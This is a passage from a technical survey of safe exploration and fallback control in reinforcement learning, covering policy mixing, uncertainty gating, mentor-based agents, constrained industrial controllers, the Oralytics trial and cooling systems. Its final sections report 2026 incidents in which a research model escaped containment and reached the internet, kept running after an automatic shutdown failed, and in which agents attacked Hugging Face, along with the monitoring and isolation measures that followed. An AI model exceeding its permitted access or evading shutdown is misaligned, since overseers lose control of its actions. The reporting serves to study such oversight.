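SPIN chooses a policy between episodes, whereas other controllers decide at every step how far to trust the learned policy. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, designed RL-AR for systems with an approximate model, such as a model of a new patient based on other patients' records. A safe controller uses this model to plan several steps ahead within the safety limits. A reinforcement learning agent proposes its own action, and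 RL-AR mixes the two:

$$a=\beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}}+(1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{RL}}.$$

The weight $\beta(s)$ starts close to 1 in every state. Training lowers it in states where the learned action appears to give a higher long-term reward. If the safe dose of a drug is 4 units and the agent proposes 10, the patient receives 4.3 units when $\beta$ is 0.95 and 7 units when $\beta$ is 0.5.

Tian and colleagues report that RL-AR stayed safe throughout training in simulated critical systems, even when the model's parameters were wrong by more than 60%. It eventually performed about as well as standard methods that ignore safety. They also prove that the mixture's expected reward stays close to the safe controller's while β is near 1.

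However, this does not prove that every mixed action is safe. If the safe controller steers left around an obstacle and the agent steers right, an equal mixture of the two actions sends the agent straight into it.

RL-AR may also return control to the trusted policy too slowly after a regime change. This is an inference from its update rule, since Tian and colleagues assume that the real environment doesn't change. By then, β will be low in the states the agent visits most, so the learned policy will mostly be in control there. β can rise again only after new experience has lowered the estimated value of the learned actions, and RL-AR also keeps training on stored experience from the old regime.

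Li's *RSCA* proposes a signal that depends on the current state. Many agents use an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but Li argues that low entropy should not also be taken as a sign that the agent knows what it is doing. A well-trained policy has low entropy because it has settled on particular actions, and it may keep choosing them just as firmly when conditions change.

RSCA therefore trains several neural networks to predict the next state and measures how much their predictions differ. Strong disagreement gives more control to a slower, more careful planner instead of encouraging exploration. At each step, the planner takes over with probability

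$$w_t=0.9\,w_{t-1}+0.1\,\sigma\bigl(k(U_t-\tau)\bigr),$$

where $U_t$ is the disagreement, τ is a threshold, $k$ sets how sharply the gate responds, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Li calls the memory in this rule hysteresis, although it is a running average and not a pair of thresholds.

The memory reduced rapid switching by 96% in noisy conditions, but it delays the handover. If disagreement suddenly becomes very high, $w_t$ takes seven steps to rise from 0 to above 0.5. In a pole-balancing test with increasing gravity, the controller with memory failed in 20% of episodes at the highest gravity, while a version without memory failed in none. A better design might hand over immediately and return control slowly.

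The experiments only weakly support Li's main argument. Li trained the fast policy with a penalty on entropy, whereas standard methods reward entropy, so the policy was bound to have low entropy. A controller that relies on disagreement between networks can also miss a regime change. If all the networks learned the old dynamics well, they may make the same wrong prediction in a familiar state. The controller can detect this only by comparing predictions with the actual outcomes.

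It still makes sense to keep the exploration bonus separate from the safety gate, because the bonus attracts the agent to uncertain states, while the gate should keep it away from those that might be dangerous. The gate can restrict which actions are available, and the bonus can then influence the choice among them.

### Why trying everything is fatal

A fallback is most valuable when mistakes are permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent designed to succeed in every possible environment will eventually destroy itself if it keeps getting the chance.

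Their agent acts forever without being reset and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It cannot rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including environments with traps or with regime changes at arbitrary times. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

$$V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^\pi$ is the agent's expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from that point. This is a modest standard because it ignores opportunities the agent has already lost, so an agent in a trap where every action earns nothing meets it perfectly.

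The theorem also assumes that the agent's expected future reward never comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left without any such opportunity. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable machine in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

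To see why, suppose that a robot has entered a reactor five times and never does so again, although it often has the chance. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment that gives perfect rewards forever after the sixth visit. If it never makes that visit, it is not optimal in that environment. The same argument applies after any number of visits, so the robot has to keep entering the reactor.

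If each visit has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 visits is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is below 0.005%. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that need to be optimal only on average over time. For these agents, either the event happens or opportunities for it stop occurring regularly.

The theorem does not specify how long this takes. A designer can avoid its conclusion by giving up optimality in some environments, for example by forbidding the robot to enter the reactor. The robot would then not find out if a regime change made entering useful, as with any banned action.

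An agent that explores only when it expects to benefit may also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 at first, with a 50% chance of switching permanently to 1 at some unknown time and a 50% chance of staying at 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth less than 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the certain reward, so the agent never tries it again. This is sensible given the agent's beliefs, but it means the agent will miss the regime change if it happens later.

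### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' alternative, an agent called Mentee, aims only to do at least as well as its mentor in the long run. When Mentee explores, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs.

Mentee hands over more often when it expects to learn more. It assigns a probability $w(m)$ to each combination $m$ of an environment and a mentor policy. If watching the mentor would change these probabilities to $w'(m)$, the information gained is

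$$\sum_m w'(m)\ln\frac{w'(m)}{w(m)}.$$

Suppose that only two combinations are possible and that the mentor's next action will reveal which is true. The expected information gain is 0.69 nats if Mentee assigns them equal probability, but only 0.06 nats if it already assigns one of them a probability of 99%. Because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, the total information it can gain is also finite, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls towards zero.

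Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers and that rewards far enough in the future hardly matter to Mentee. In a simple simulation with traps and a weak mentor, an approximation of Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. They used an approximation because no computer could maintain beliefs about every computable environment.

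The guarantee covers long-run reward, not individual actions. Mentee may still take an action its mentor never took if its model predicts a high reward. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier, stricter method by Vanessa Kosoy that lets an agent take an action in a state only after the mentor has taken it there. That works when the number of states is limited, but not when the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice.

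Another option is to let the mentor veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the mentor can reliably recognise danger, because it interferes less with the agent. But a mentor may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions only because they would never think of it, and may not recognise the danger when the agent proposes it.

### How often the agent has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied how few questions an agent can ask a mentor and still avoid catastrophe. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even a payoff of 0.99 in every round means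 less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 500 rounds.

Their first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, suppose an agent faces 100 unrelated situations, each with one safe action and one fatal one. If it asks about 90 of them and guesses in the other ten, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival.

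The positive result holds under two conditions. First, the mentor's action for one input must be nearly as safe for very similar inputs. Second, the mentor's policy must belong to a class that standard online learning methods can learn, such as rules under which a car brakes below a certain distance. Then, as the run gets longer, the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor approaches zero, and so does the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor.

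The agent acts on its own prediction only if it has seen the mentor take the same action for a similar input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, there are two possible actions, and inputs count as similar if they fall in the same interval of width 0.01. There are then 100 intervals, so at most 200 questions can confirm a predicted action for the first time. Other questions correct wrong predictions, which become rarer as the agent learns. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the confirmations take up at most 0.2% of the rounds.

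In follow-up work from 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to Markov decision processes in which some transitions are irreversible.

### A change the mentor has not seen

The theorems barely cover mentors who are themselves unprepared for a regime change, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Mentee's guarantee formally covers changing environments, and surprising observations should make it hand control to the mentor more often, because they make its beliefs uncertain again. However, this happens only after a surprise, so if a bridge has held 10,000 times, Mentee has little reason to defer before the crossing on which the bridge collapses.

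How well Plaut and colleagues' agent handles a regime change depends largely on whether the change is visible in the input. If a plant starts to run much hotter and the input includes temperature, the new inputs will differ from the old ones and the agent will ask the mentor for help. If a catalyst has degraded and no sensor measures it, the inputs will look familiar, and the agent will follow advice the mentor gave under the old regime.

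An agent with a change detector could discard the old advice after a change, but it would then have to ask the mentor again. If it needed 200 questions in each regime and regimes lasted 10,000 rounds on average, it would ask in 2% of rounds for as long as changes continued. The rate could fall to zero only if changes became rarer or the agent could reuse advice when an old regime returned.

The mentor's answers may also be wrong. An operator who has never seen the new fault may recommend the usual response, and an agent that copies it damages the plant even though it performs as well as its mentor. Mentee could eventually learn to do better, but the damage may be permanent by then.

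A mentor who recognises that the situation is new can instead choose an action likely to be safe in either regime, such as reducing the load. The agent can help by including the detector's alarm and the unusual readings with its question, since the operator may otherwise assume nothing has changed.

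## Limits used in working systems

An operator can step in only if the agent's exploration leaves enough time to react. Engineers who run learning controllers on real equipment therefore tend to limit the agent's commands directly, for example by capping the correction to a motor's torque or keeping a fan's speed within a permitted range. These limits do not depend on what the agent has learned, so they still apply after a regime change. They may still fail to prevent harm, because the engineers chose them for the conditions they knew.

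### A machine that relearns after a shift

A mechatronic system combines mechanical parts with motors, sensors and software. *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* explains that conventional controllers for industrial machines are designed more for robustness than for adaptivity. They work under many operating conditions but perform less well in each than they could.

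Residual reinforcement learning keeps the conventional controller and adds a learned correction to its command. In a simple constrained version, the machine receives

$$u_t=u^{\text{conv}}_t+\Delta u_t,\qquad |\Delta u_t|\le c\,|u^{\text{conv}}_t|.$$

If $c$ is 0.1 and the conventional controller commands a torque of 50 newton-metres, the machine receives between 45 and 55. Even a badly wrong correction after a regime change can shift the command by only 10%. But this protects the machine only if the conventional controller still works in the new regime and can tolerate a 10% error. The limit also restricts what the agent can achieve. If a heavier load needs 60 newton-metres and the conventional controller still commands 50, the machine receives at most 55.

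*Dual regularized policy updating and shiftpoint detection for automated deployment* (Vantilborgh, Staessens and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that detects a shift in the machine and then updates its policy under regularisation. Regularisation generally adds a penalty to the training objective, and for policy updates the penalty usually grows with the distance from an earlier policy.

A single motor command shows how such a penalty works. Suppose that the policy draws the command from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that expected reward rises by $g$ for each unit that the average command moves. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one, moving the average by Δ has a net benefit of

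$$g\Delta-\beta\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is greatest at $\Delta=g\sigma^2/\beta$. With $g=1$ and $\sigma=2$, the command moves 2 units if β is 2 and only 1 unit if β is 4.

A false alarm should therefore hurt performance less than it does in an algorithm that restarts. If the machine has not changed and its policy was already good, $g$ is close to zero and the update barely moves the command.

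The effect of the penalty also depends on the reference policy. Penalizing distance from the most recent policy limits only the speed of relearning, so ten updates of 1 unit can still move the command by 10. Penalizing distance from the policy before the alarm limits the total change, but the machine may never reach the command it now needs.

Both penalties are only soft limits. They also ignore the direction of the change, although a small move towards a mechanical stop may do more damage than a large move away from it. Automatic relearning can start without an engineer's approval, so the machine's emergency stop and travel limits should work independently of the learned policy.

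### A trial that keeps randomising

Oralytics is a phone app that sends messages encouraging people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Anna Trella, Susan Murphy and colleagues developed the reinforcement learning algorithm that decides when to send them. Each participant uses an electric toothbrush whose built-in sensors supply the data for the reward. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the algorithm makes two decisions a day, before the morning and evening brushing times. This adds up to 140 decisions over a participant's ten weeks.

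The designers had brushing data from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days, but nobody in that study received messages. The algorithm therefore had to learn during the trial how messages would affect people.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a gradual introduction of the algorithm, with a pilot of 10 people in spring 2023 and a main trial of 70 from that autumn. About five people joined the main trial every two weeks and each stayed for 70 days, so about 25 took part at a time. A fault found quickly would have affected about a third of the participants.

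*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the Oralytics algorithm as a generalisation of Thompson sampling. Standard Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. As evidence accumulates, that probability approaches 0 or 1 and exploration almost stops. Oralytics instead keeps the probability of sending a message between a lower and an upper bound. With bounds of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the app would still send a message at about 28 of a participant's 140 decision times if messages seemed useless, and withhold one at about 28 if they seemed to work very well.

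This costs some reward, but it lets researchers work out afterwards whether the messages had any effect. Suppose that they have none, that good brushers always brush for 120 seconds and that poor brushers always brush for 60. The algorithm happens to send messages to good brushers with probability 0.8 and to poor brushers with probability 0.2. After 100 decisions for each group, the results are as follows:

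| | Good brushers | Poor brushers | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message sent | 80 | 20 | 108 s | 90 s |
| No message | 20 | 80 | 72 s | 90 s |

In the plain averages, a message appears to add 36 seconds. To correct this, an analyst divides each result by the probability of the decision the algorithm made. The 20 poor brushers and the 80 good brushers who got a message then count as 100 each, and the difference disappears. If the probabilities had been 1 and 0, weighting could not have helped, because the data would contain no good brushers without a message and no poor brushers with one.

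The size of the lower bound also affects how much data the analysis needs. The next table covers the case where the algorithm always selects the option it estimates to be worse with probability equal to the lower bound, and where outcomes have the same variance with and without a message.

| Lower bound | Uses of the less favoured option in 140 decisions | Largest weight on one result | Data needed, compared with an even split |
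|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 5 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 2.8 times |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 100 | 25 times |

A bound of 0.2 therefore lets the algorithm personalise its messages substantially, though it requires moderately more data. A bound of 0.01 would make the later comparison almost useless in a trial of 70 people.

The lower bound also makes probing permanent. With 25 people in the trial and 50 decisions a day, a bound of 0.2 guarantees about ten uses of the less favoured option every day. If people grow tired of the messages, or start responding to a kind of prompt they used to ignore, the data will eventually show it. Permanent probing is acceptable here because an unnecessary message is at worst annoying.

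### Monitoring and fallback in the trial

Trella and colleagues also built an automatic monitoring system based on what they call algorithm fidelity. An algorithm with high fidelity protects participants and keeps the data usable for later analysis. The system checks whether the algorithm is working as intended, which is a different task from detecting changes in people's behaviour.

In practice, a data fault is easy to confuse with a real change in behavior. If a toothbrush loses its Bluetooth connection, the missing data may look as if the person has stopped brushing. An algorithm that treats the gap as no brushing could then estimate that its latest messages reduced brushing. A check on the data connection can prevent this error, but a detector that uses only the reward cannot distinguish a lost connection from a real drop in brushing.

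A trial also needs a fallback that protects both its scientific value and the participants' experience on days when the algorithm cannot calculate a decision. If the app sends a message with a fixed probability such as 0.5 on those days, analysts can weight the results in the same way as the others. Sending no messages would set the probability of a message to zero and leave those days without a comparison.

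The researchers running the trial could stop the algorithm, and each participant could switch off notifications. Changing the algorithm partway would have made the results harder to interpret, so the researchers had good reason to leave it alone unless it malfunctioned. After the trial, they resampled the data to re-evaluate their design decisions and study how the algorithm had behaved.

### Small steps in a data centre

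In 2018 Nevena Lazic and colleagues at Google described a controller that learned to cool data centres by adjusting fan speeds and the flow of cold water in the units that cool the air. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the controller first explores at random within safe limits and fits a linear model that predicts temperature and airflow from recent readings and commands. It then applies model-predictive control, using the model to plan a sequence of commands and planning again at each step, which reduces the effect of model errors and unexpected disturbances.

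Lazic and colleagues let each command wander in small random steps inside a range that the operators had approved. In simplified form, the exploration rule is

$$u_{t+1}=\text{clip}\bigl(u_t+\delta_t,\ u_{\min},\ u_{\max}\bigr),\qquad |\delta_t|\le \delta_{\max},$$

where "clip" moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. For example, suppose that a fan may run at 40% to 80% of full speed, starts at 60%, and may change by at most 2 percentage points every five minutes. It then needs at least 50 minutes to reach either end of the range. If the server floor starts to warm up, an operator has time to notice and intervene. An agent that picked any speed within the range could jump from 80% to 40% at once.

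The step limit slows learning. If a test input varies half as much, estimating its effect with the same precision takes about four times as many measurements, given the same measurement noise. Even so, Lazic and colleagues reported that a few hours of exploration were enough for the controller to regulate the server floor safely and more efficiently than the existing controllers.

The approved range does not account for failures in the cooling equipment. If two of ten cooling units fail, a fan speed that used to be safe may no longer remove enough heat. Replanning corrects small errors, but the model still overestimates the remaining units' cooling capacity until new data correct it. The operators would have to narrow the range or take over. Also in 2018, DeepMind and Google announced a system that controlled data-centre cooling directly. They said operators could switch from AI control back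 to the site's ordinary automation at any time.

### From data centres to other buildings

Commercial buildings are harder to cool in some ways, because demand changes as people come and go and the controller has to coordinate several chillers. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested a controller at two real facilities with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The controller saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

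*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two kinds of safety limit in this system. Action constraints restrict the commands themselves, so the controller can guarantee that it meets them. Observation constraints apply to future sensor readings, such as a water temperature, which the controller can only predict. Each observation constraint has its own time horizon. The controller rejects any action that fails either test and picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it uses the uncertainty in its predictions to explore, but only among actions that pass both tests.

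After a regime change, a controller can still enforce its action constraints, but it may violate its observation constraints. If a chiller loses part of its capacity, the controller still keeps every command within its permitted range. However, it predicts water temperature using data from the undamaged chiller, so it may accept an action that soon makes the water too warm. Engineers should therefore rely on action constraints as much as possible to protect against unfamiliar faults. Observation constraints need a margin for error, and the predictions behind them need to be checked promptly against real readings.

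Evidence for wider use is limited. The 2026 survey counts Luo and colleagues' work as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive control. The dispute is partly about terminology. Lazic and colleagues' controller explored to learn a model, and its step limits are useful whatever the method is called. But energy savings from a predictive controller are weak evidence that operators will accept an agent that keeps exploring.

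### Language-model agents and a stored web

An agent built on a language model may open websites and run code, so its exploratory actions can affect other people's systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes tighter containment for training and testing the company's most capable models. These models no longer have live internet access during reinforcement learning. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents still have browsers and coding tools, but use them in an "offline world" of stored web pages and can communicate only with authorised agents. They can try many actions there without touching a live website, and nobody has to predict which of those actions would be harmful. However, stored pages cannot respond in every way that live ones do, so a model's first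 use of the live web may itself be a regime change.

OpenAI had paused this training because a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company statement that gives this date, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cites the same date from OpenAI's incident report. A Reuters report by Singh gives 2 September, which is probably a misprint. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that it still ran without live internet access in mid-November. Complete isolation is difficult because a training system needs some connections, such as those used for logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own test agents found weaknesses in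 almost every service it had left connected, and that the company has since tightened its network restrictions. Full physical separation would be stricter, but the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler doubts that it would be worthwhile, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

### Automatic alarms and human decisions

Only Vantilborgh and colleagues' controller detects regime changes automatically as part of its learning process. The cooling controllers and Oralytics adapt as new measurements arrive, but they do not classify a change as lasting or temporary. A cooling controller replans the same way for a hot afternoon as for a failing pump, and the operators have to work out which has occurred. Oralytics' automatic monitor can report a system fault, but researchers have to judge whether participants have changed.

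OpenAI also uses automatic monitoring, but to detect unsafe behaviour and containment breaches rather than regime changes. The September incident shows why an alarm also needs a reliable way to stop the agent. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. A working shutdown could have prevented most of that extra running time, whereas a faster detector could have saved at most 15 minutes.

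People also decided when exploration could resume. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused runs that could execute code or reach the internet and reviewed each type of work separately before restarting it. The September pause lasted about eleven days. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during that pause, argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.
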